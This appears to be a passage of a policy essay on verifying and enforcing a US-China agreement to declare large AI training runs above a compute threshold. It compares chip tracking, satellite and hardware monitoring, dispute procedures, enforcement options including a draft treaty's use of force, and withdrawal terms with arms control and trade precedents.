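The Council of Europe's 2020 feasibility study gave three reasons for a framework. Detailed rules might be premature, more states might accept general ones, and rigid regulation might obstruct innovation. The first reason is still persuasive, since a list of dangerous systems written in 2020 would have missed many that exist now. The second has less support so far, because only one signatory had ratified the convention more than two years after it opened, even though negotiators had removed most of the demanding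 provisions. Slow parliamentary procedures may explain part of the delay.

The main objection to a framework is that AI may advance too quickly for parties to strengthen it in time. The Council of Europe began work on its AI convention in 2019. It published the first draft in June 2022, five months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the convention was still not in force at the end of 2026. Parties have two years to submit their first reports, so some may not arrive until 2029 or later. Protocols with specific limits would take further negotiation and ratification.

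The convention is also hard to tighten. Every party must accept an amendment before it takes effect, whereas a two-thirds vote could tighten the Montreal Protocol's limits. Willing governments could write a separate protocol on AI, but it would not bind the others.

Governments sometimes move much faster. They adopted the convention on nuclear accident notification in September 1986, five months after the Chernobyl disaster, and it entered into force the next month. The duty was narrow, and every government could see why it was needed. An AI disaster might produce the same urgency, but relying on one would be reckless, because the first serious accident might do enormous or permanent harm.

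The hybrid that Villalobos and Maas propose would reduce this dependence on a disaster. Incident notification is an obvious choice for an early, specific duty, since the United States and China have already agreed in principle to a channel. They would still have to define an incident, set a deadline and decide what to disclose. They would also need a way to learn of incidents the other side did not report, and AI accidents release nothing as easy to detect as radiation.

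## Verifying and enforcing an AI agreement

An AI accident may leave nothing that a foreign government can detect, but training an advanced model takes thousands of specialised chips, a large building and a great deal of electricity. Most proposals for a verifiable AI agreement therefore start with training.

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes a test case in which the United States and China agree to declare in advance any training run that will use more than a set amount of computation, called a compute threshold. The agreement forbids a run above the threshold unless the government has declared it and accepts monitoring. Both countries may keep developing AI as fast as they like, but each gets some warning of what the other is about to build.

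Daley does not give a number for the threshold. Engineers measure training computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists four proposals that would ban training above limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. The example here uses a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP because the European Union's AI Act already uses that figure to identify the models it regulates most strictly.

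This duty is precise but fairly shallow, because a government may carry out any run it has declared. In the earlier formula for the expected cost of breach, the clear number raises the chance that proven conduct counts as a breach. The parties would still have to resolve some ambiguities, such as when work in several data centres counts as one run.

### What the two governments would have to check

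Suppose an American company declares a run of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP on 20,000 chips, which would take about five weeks. China needs to know whether the run matches the declaration, whether the company's other chips are doing undeclared work, and whether any large American data centre is missing from the list.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the task in much the same way. They propose six largely independent "layers" of verification and think that each could verify compliance on its own if fully developed. The table lists these layers and some supporting methods.

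| Method | What it could show | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Chip inventories | How many chips a country has, and who owns them | Feasible for new chips, incomplete for existing ones |
| Satellite images and power records | Large undeclared data centres | Usable now, weak for small or hidden sites |
| On-site inspection | Whether chips and cables match the declaration | Usable now, but intrusive |
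| Security features in chips (layer 1) | What each chip computed | Needs years of research and deployment |
| Taps on network cables (layer 2) | What data moved between chips or left the building | Designs exist, but need building and testing |
| Power and other sensors, with re-running of declared work (layer 3) | Whether the declared work is real and accounts for all the computation | Needs research and a facility that both sides trust |
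| Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence (layers 4–6) | Hidden sites and false declarations | Usable now, with uncertain results |

#### Finding chips and data centres

A chip inventory can begin at the factory, because very few companies can make advanced AI chips. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates almost all of the most advanced processors, three companies make the memory they need, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines needed to print them. Inspectors at a few plants could therefore record nearly every new advanced chip.

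Existing chips are harder to trace. The research institute Epoch AI has linked 15.7 million of about 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them, but has traced only 15 per cent of the total to specific buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace most of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. One per cent of those, gathered in one place, could probably finish a 10²⁵ FLOP training run in a few weeks.

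Satellite images can reveal large data centres by their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100 chips, a common Nvidia model, draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that is unusual for a building of its size. One program for classifying satellite images identified every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all those below. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or hotel. Electricity records also become less useful at about the same point, because many ordinary businesses use similar amounts of power.

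The next table compares these detection limits with the time a run would take if each chip worked at half the H100's maximum speed. The last column follows Koopmanschap and Barten.

| Number of H100 chips | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP | Finding the site from outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 6 hours | 2 days | 23 days | Likely, and concealment is difficult |
| 10,000 | 2 days | 23 days | 8 months | Likely, unless the state hides it |
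| 1,000 | 23 days | 8 months | 6 years | Difficult |
| 100 | 8 months | 6 years | 64 years | Very difficult |

A threshold of 10²⁵ suits current detection methods fairly well. A site small enough to escape satellite detection would need about eight months to reach it, giving employees more time to report the site and the other government more time to notice it. At 10²⁴, the same site would need less than a month.

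These limits are uncertain in both directions. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out that a government working hard at concealment could hide sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips. But their satellite estimate relies on a single public analysis, and intelligence agencies can probably do better.

#### Checking what the chips did

Finding a data centre does not reveal what its chips are computing. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reports that software has recognised AI training from power use, network traffic and similar signals with 95 per cent accuracy. That result came from cooperative conditions, and nobody has systematically tested the method on operators who disguise their work.

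Inspectors inside the building can use simpler evidence. With the methods of 2025, training required much faster connections between chips than running a finished model did. If the operator says a data centre only answers users' questions, inspectors can check whether the cables between its chips are slow enough to make large-scale training impractical.

Meters built into the chips would be more direct. Nvidia's H100 already counts its own operations, but its counters are meant for finding faults, and an owner could tamper with them. Ansari rates 20 hardware mechanisms and finds that those most useful for verifying a treaty are the least developed. He cites an estimate that developing secure meters would take 18 months to four years, and putting them into enough chips another four years. If work began in 2027, secure meters would be widespread between 2032 and 2035.

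Devices outside the chips could be ready sooner. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026), which builds on the "digital perimeters" proposed by Harack and colleagues in 2025, describes a device that would sit on the cables between a data centre and the outside world and compute a hash of everything that passes. A hash is a short code that changes if anyone alters the data. The company would keep the data, and the foreign inspectors would receive only the codes. Later, the inspectors would pick codes at random, and the company would have to supply the matching data to a secure facility, which would check it without showing it to the inspectors.

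Random checks work well against widespread cheating. If a company has falsified one record in every 1,000, then 3,200 checks have a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one false record:

1 − 0.999³²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.96

The result does not depend on how many millions of records there are. But if the company has falsified only one in 100,000, the same number of checks has about a 3 per cent chance of finding a false one. The device also cannot stop an undeclared run inside the building. It is meant to make smuggling the results out through the monitored cables infeasible. Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team could develop a demonstration model in a few months, so governments could test this fairly cheaply.

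Inspectors could also repeat randomly chosen parts of the declared training on a separate, trusted cluster to see whether the results match. They would then compare the total declared computation with what the data centre could have done. If the American company had declared only 10²⁵ FLOP for its 20,000 chips over five weeks, inspectors would find the declared work genuine but could ask how the company used the other two-thirds of the chips' capacity. This comparison requires good estimates of how efficiently the chips were working, which Baker and colleagues list as an unsolved research problem.

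#### Asking people

Whistleblower programmes need no new technology. The draft treaty discussed below would cancel confidentiality contracts that stop employees from reporting violations, and would offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. Paying whistleblowers might also help. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an American programme for reporting financial misconduct, which pays informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties collected and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

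Relying on insiders to report violations would probably work better at a company that employs thousands of people than in a small military project with carefully chosen staff. The defector who revealed the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme came forward seventeen years after the ban opened for signature. That delay would be too long for a two-country AI agreement, but a government planning a secret training run could not be sure that all its engineers would keep quiet.

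### Who could accuse, and who would decide

Koopmanschap and Barten cover detection but not how the parties would settle a dispute. The most detailed answer comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that wants to halt the development of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a full treaty text with commentary.

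Their agreement demands much more than Daley's. It would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP, require approval above 10²², and restrict research that makes training more efficient. No owner could keep more computing power outside a monitored facility than 16 H100 chips provide, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. But its dispute procedure could also work for Daley's simpler agreement.

#### A complaint step by step

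Suppose China suspects that a data centre in Texas is carrying out an undeclared run. Under the draft, the complaint would go as follows:

1. China notifies the United States, the head of the agreement's technical body and its Executive Council.
2. The United States acknowledges the complaint within 36 hours and explains itself within five days. The Chemical Weapons Convention, the model for this article, allows ten.
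3. If the answer does not satisfy China, it can ask the Council for help, including a challenge inspection.
4. If the Council approves an inspection, the United States must admit inspectors within 24 hours. Officials may search people and vehicles that leave the site in the meantime.
5. If the Council finds a violation, it can require more monitoring, make the United States give up chips, call for sanctions or recommend stronger action.

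Even if the Council acted immediately, inspectors might not arrive until six days after the complaint. A 10²⁵ FLOP run on 10,000 chips takes about 23 days, so inspectors could catch it in progress if China noticed it during the first two weeks. On 100,000 chips, the run would finish before the United States had to explain it. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that even the five-day deadline may be too long.

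#### The problem of a two-member council

At first, the Executive Council would consist only of the United States and China, and it could approve an inspection only by consensus. The United States could therefore block the inspection in Texas. The draft copies the Chemical Weapons Convention's inspection but, unlike the convention, gives the accused state a veto. A finding of violation would also need consensus. The American–Russian commission on the INF Treaty had a similar rule and never settled the missile dispute.

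The draft partly makes up for this. Each country would run its own verification effort and receive everything the technical body learned. China could therefore reach its own conclusion, and an American refusal to admit inspectors would count as evidence. Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could also make such a refusal a breach in itself, following the example of nuclear safeguards.

For declared runs, the veto has the opposite effect, because inspectors from both countries must give written approval before any run above 10²² FLOP begins. China could block a run by withholding its signature, without having to accuse anyone. This is a strong protection against cheating, but it would also let each country delay the other's companies for commercial reasons. Daley's agreement would not give either country this power, because a properly declared and monitored run may go ahead.

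#### Automatic triggers

The Chemical Weapons Convention's challenge inspection has gone unused partly because accusations are politically damaging to make. Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose automatic triggers for an AI agreement, so that an event the parties had defined in advance would lead to an inspection without any government having to make an accusation.

In the example, the trigger could be a sensor that stops reporting for more than an hour, or a run that exceeds its declared computation by 10%. The Paris Agreement's committee already opens some cases automatically when a document is missing. These triggers would be harder to judge than a missing document, because sensors break and measurements vary.

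False alarms could overwhelm the inspectors. Suppose a system checks 400 data centres every day and raises a false alarm in one check out of 1,000. It would produce about 146 false alarms a year, while the draft allows at most 20 challenge inspections a year in any one country. It would therefore be sensible to start with a small response, such as requesting records within a day, and to visit only if the records do not explain the alarm. Both governments would also have to trust whoever ran the system, or they would argue about the alarms rather than the alleged violations.

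### What would follow a breach

Daley wants the parties to agree in advance on graduated consequences, such as extra inspections and then suspending access to each other's markets. Timing matters more than severity, because if China discovers the Texas run only after the company has finished and copied the model, the discovery comes too late to serve as a warning.

A temporary halt would fit this problem well. The developer would lose time while inspectors found out what happened, but could resume if the alarm was false. The customs suspension in the US–Mexico labour mechanism puts similar early pressure on companies. An AI agreement could stop deliveries of new chips to a company until it accounted for the missing computation. It is uncertain whether the American government would halt its own leading company at China's request.

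#### The draft's "Protective Actions"

The draft treaty goes much further. Article XII allows a state to act on its own if it has "credible evidence" that someone is trying to build superintelligence in violation of the agreement. The state may sabotage the work through a cyberattack, seize chips or bomb a data centre.

The article requires the action to be necessary and proportionate. The state must first try measures such as sanctions, except in emergencies. It must publish its targets and the conditions under which it will stop, and it may not seize territory or overthrow a government. The other parties promise not to retaliate against an action that meets the conditions. The Executive Council reviews each action afterwards.

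Scher and colleagues argue that states would use force against such a threat whatever the treaty said, so clear rules would strengthen deterrence and limit abuse. That is a fair reason to write the conditions down. But the acting state decides for itself whether its evidence is credible, and if it belongs to the Council, it can veto a finding that it acted wrongly. The risk is greater because another article of the treaty creates a presumption that any unauthorised training above the limits aims at superintelligence. A disagreement over how much computation a company used could therefore become a legal argument for an attack.

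The commentary cites the Israeli and American attacks on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 as a precedent, but notes that precedents show only that states can take such measures, not that the measures work. Inspectors lost access after those attacks, which supports that caution. If one nuclear power attacked another's data centre, it could also start a war. Daley's agreement covers only the declaration of training runs, and force would be a disproportionate response to a failure to declare one.

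### How the agreement would end

A government will be more willing to accept an agreement if it knows how to leave it. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) surveys the exit terms of earlier arms control and environmental treaties. Many contain the usual clause allowing withdrawal in extraordinary events, but none defines what would show that the treaty had achieved its purpose and could end.

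This gap matters more for AI, because limits might become unnecessary if researchers learned to make advanced systems safe. Finke considers several tests for relaxing a limit on computation. A council of experts could judge the risk, but governments might disagree with its judgment. A period without AI accidents would be easier to observe, but someone could stage an accident to keep the limits in place. A good record under the limits also would not prove that development without them was safe.

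Finke therefore recommends that the agreement last five years while a new organisation works out the conditions. If the parties cannot agree on them by then, they may extend the agreement by two years or end it. Since an extension also needs agreement, a government that wanted the limits gone could presumably refuse every proposal and wait. The United States–Mexico–Canada Agreement handles this better, since the parties still had ten years to bargain after the United States refused to renew it in 2026.

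The two proposals also differ on leaving early.

| | Scher and colleagues | Finke |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | Unlimited | Five years, then new conditions, an extension or an end |
| Notice of withdrawal | 12 months | 4 months |
| What the leaving state must do | Remove or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment | Nothing specified |
| After withdrawal | Other states may still take protective actions against it | Not covered |

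Finke chose four months because that is about the shortest time in which anyone has built a large data centre, so a member would have time to respond if a country outside the agreement began to catch up. Scher and colleagues want to stop a state from leaving and immediately racing ahead, but a government that leaves because it wants more powerful AI is unlikely to surrender its chips first. Scher and colleagues mention stronger measures, including switches that would let each country permanently disable the other's chips, but left them out of the draft. Withdrawal is less of a problem for an agreement that only provides warning, because a notice of withdrawal is itself a warning.

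### How AI compares with trade and arms control

| | Trade | Arms control | AI training |
|---|---|---|---|
| What outsiders can see | Published laws, tariffs and delays at the border, but not every subsidy | Missile silos and bases, but little inside laboratories | Large data centres and chip sales, but not the work inside |
| Who holds the evidence | Governments and exporters | The inspected state, inspectors and intelligence agencies | AI developers and data centre operators |
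| Trigger | A government's complaint | A schedule of inspections or a state's accusation | A declaration, a mismatch in the records or an accusation |
| Time to a finding | Usually a year or more; nine years in the Guatemalan labour case | Weeks on paper for a challenge inspection; about six years for Iran's undeclared sites | Needs to be days or weeks |
| Remedy | Suspended trade benefits | Lost voting rights, sanctions or the end of the treaty | A halted run, surrendered chips, sanctions or, in one draft, force |
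| Can the harm be undone? | Mostly, with money, though WTO remedies rarely cover past losses | Partly, since states can destroy weapons but not knowledge | Yes while training continues, probably not once someone has copied the model |

The WTO's procedure can be slow because a tariff does much the same harm each month until the government removes it. A training run may do no harm for weeks and then produce a model that its owner can copy and hide. Regular monitoring of the kind New START used therefore suits AI better than a court that rules after the event. But New START's inspectors visited military bases, while most AI data centres belong to private companies with commercial secrets to protect, which is the basis of the strongest objection to inspection.

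### Objections

#### Inspections expose secrets

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that arms control is rare because transparency conflicts with security. As Daley summarises it, each state needs enough access to be confident that its rival is complying, but that access can reveal weaknesses that the inspecting state could exploit in a war. Iran has raised this objection to the IAEA's questions about its bombed sites.

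The conflict is more serious for some technologies than for others. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe compare missile silos, which are easy to recognise and separate from civilian industry, with biotechnology, where the same tank can produce beer, vaccines or a weapon. An AI data centre falls somewhere between the two. It is large and visible, but one building may serve ordinary customers, a company's secret research and an intelligence agency. An inspector measuring a training run could also learn how quickly the country can put its chips to military use, or how its best company trains models.

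Daley would design the monitoring so that inspectors never receive the extra information, a property he calls "filterability". The inspected country must also be able to check what the inspectors collected. The network device that Cankaya and colleagues propose tries to do both by giving inspectors only hashes and letting the company read everything sent to them. But Daley admits that nobody knows whether such methods would work against a determined state. Existing tests of minimal disclosure cover six limited tasks, none of which comes close to monitoring a national network of data centres.

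Ansari offers a more modest standard, under which equipment would reliably reveal tampering even if it could not prevent it. The IAEA already relies on this principle when it seals nuclear material. Tamper-evident equipment makes the inspectors' evidence more trustworthy, but it does less to protect the inspected country's secrets.

#### Better monitoring may make agreement harder

Daley thinks the conflict could get worse as monitoring technology improves. Better software lets inspectors draw more conclusions from the same data, including some about matters outside the agreement. A country that fears this will hand over less data. Its rival then becomes less certain of compliance, and opponents of the agreement at home use the uncertainty to demand more intrusive checks, which increases the first country's fear.

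The 1963 talks on banning nuclear tests show how hard it can be to agree on an acceptable level of uncertainty. Seismographs could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake. The Soviet Union offered three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Scientists could not determine the right number, because it depended on how much risk each government would accept. The treaty they signed that year left out underground tests. Governments negotiating an AI agreement would have the same kind of argument over how small a hidden run inspectors must be able to find.

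Daley recommends that experts from both countries test monitoring methods together before governments take fixed positions. Scientists did this for the later treaty banning all nuclear tests, but their work took two decades. An AI agreement would need much shorter rounds of testing.

His feedback loop is plausible and has historical examples to support it, though it may not happen every time. The United States and Russia covered their warheads during New START inspections, so inspectors could count them without learning much else. Inspectors might similarly be able to check whether a data centre exceeded its declared computation, if someone can build a meter that reveals only that.

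#### The leading country may not want an agreement

Some people reject any AI agreement between the United States and China because they expect the other side to cheat. Cankaya and colleagues quote US Vice President JD Vance, who, when asked about pausing dangerous AI development, said he did not know, because China might not pause too. If verification works, it directly addresses that worry.

The agreement does not help if the leading country wants to stay ahead. Daley concedes that it makes sense only if neither government expects a small lead to become a lasting monopoly. A government that expected this would gain more from surprise than from warning. Finke puts the American lead at around seven months, and nobody knows whether that is enough to be decisive.

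A duty to declare training runs restricts the leader less than a ban, so it is easier to accept. But Scher and colleagues say that the political will for their agreement does not exist, and Trump's opposition to "globalist regulation" in November 2026 suggests that a milder one would also struggle to win support. The two countries would also need help from other countries that host large data centres, since a company could otherwise move an undeclared run there.

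#### Computation is a fading measure of capability

A compute threshold works only while dangerous models need a lot of computation to train. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds every year as training methods improve. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁵ FLOP to train today would take about 10²⁴ a little over two years from now. A site with 1,000 chips could then train it in 23 days, and satellites would probably not find the site. Secure meters in chips would take far longer than two years to become widespread.

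Lowering the threshold every year would keep the written rule up to date, but inspectors would have to find ever smaller sites. Scher and colleagues would therefore also restrict research into better training methods, though this is much harder to verify. Scher reports that about half of the innovations behind two leading models needed fewer than eight H100 chips to develop, and knows of no method that could reliably find every group of chips that small. He lists 28 possible ways to check on research, from interviews to monitoring software on researchers' computers. Many would seriously intrude on ordinary scientific work.

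Models can also improve without a new training run, for instance when developers let them use more computation on each question. Daley accepts that a compute threshold gives warning of new capability but does not measure it, and that the parties would have to change what they monitor as the technology changes.

The threshold's declining effectiveness is a bigger problem for a ban than for a duty to declare projects as a warning to other governments. A ban has to catch every project that could produce a dangerous model, including small ones, while a duty to declare mainly has to catch the most advanced projects. Ansari reports that the computation used to train leading models has doubled about every six months. If that continues, the largest training runs will remain visible, and governments could raise the threshold as the runs grow. Governments would still get no warning of a rival that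 caught up by using better methods and fewer chips.
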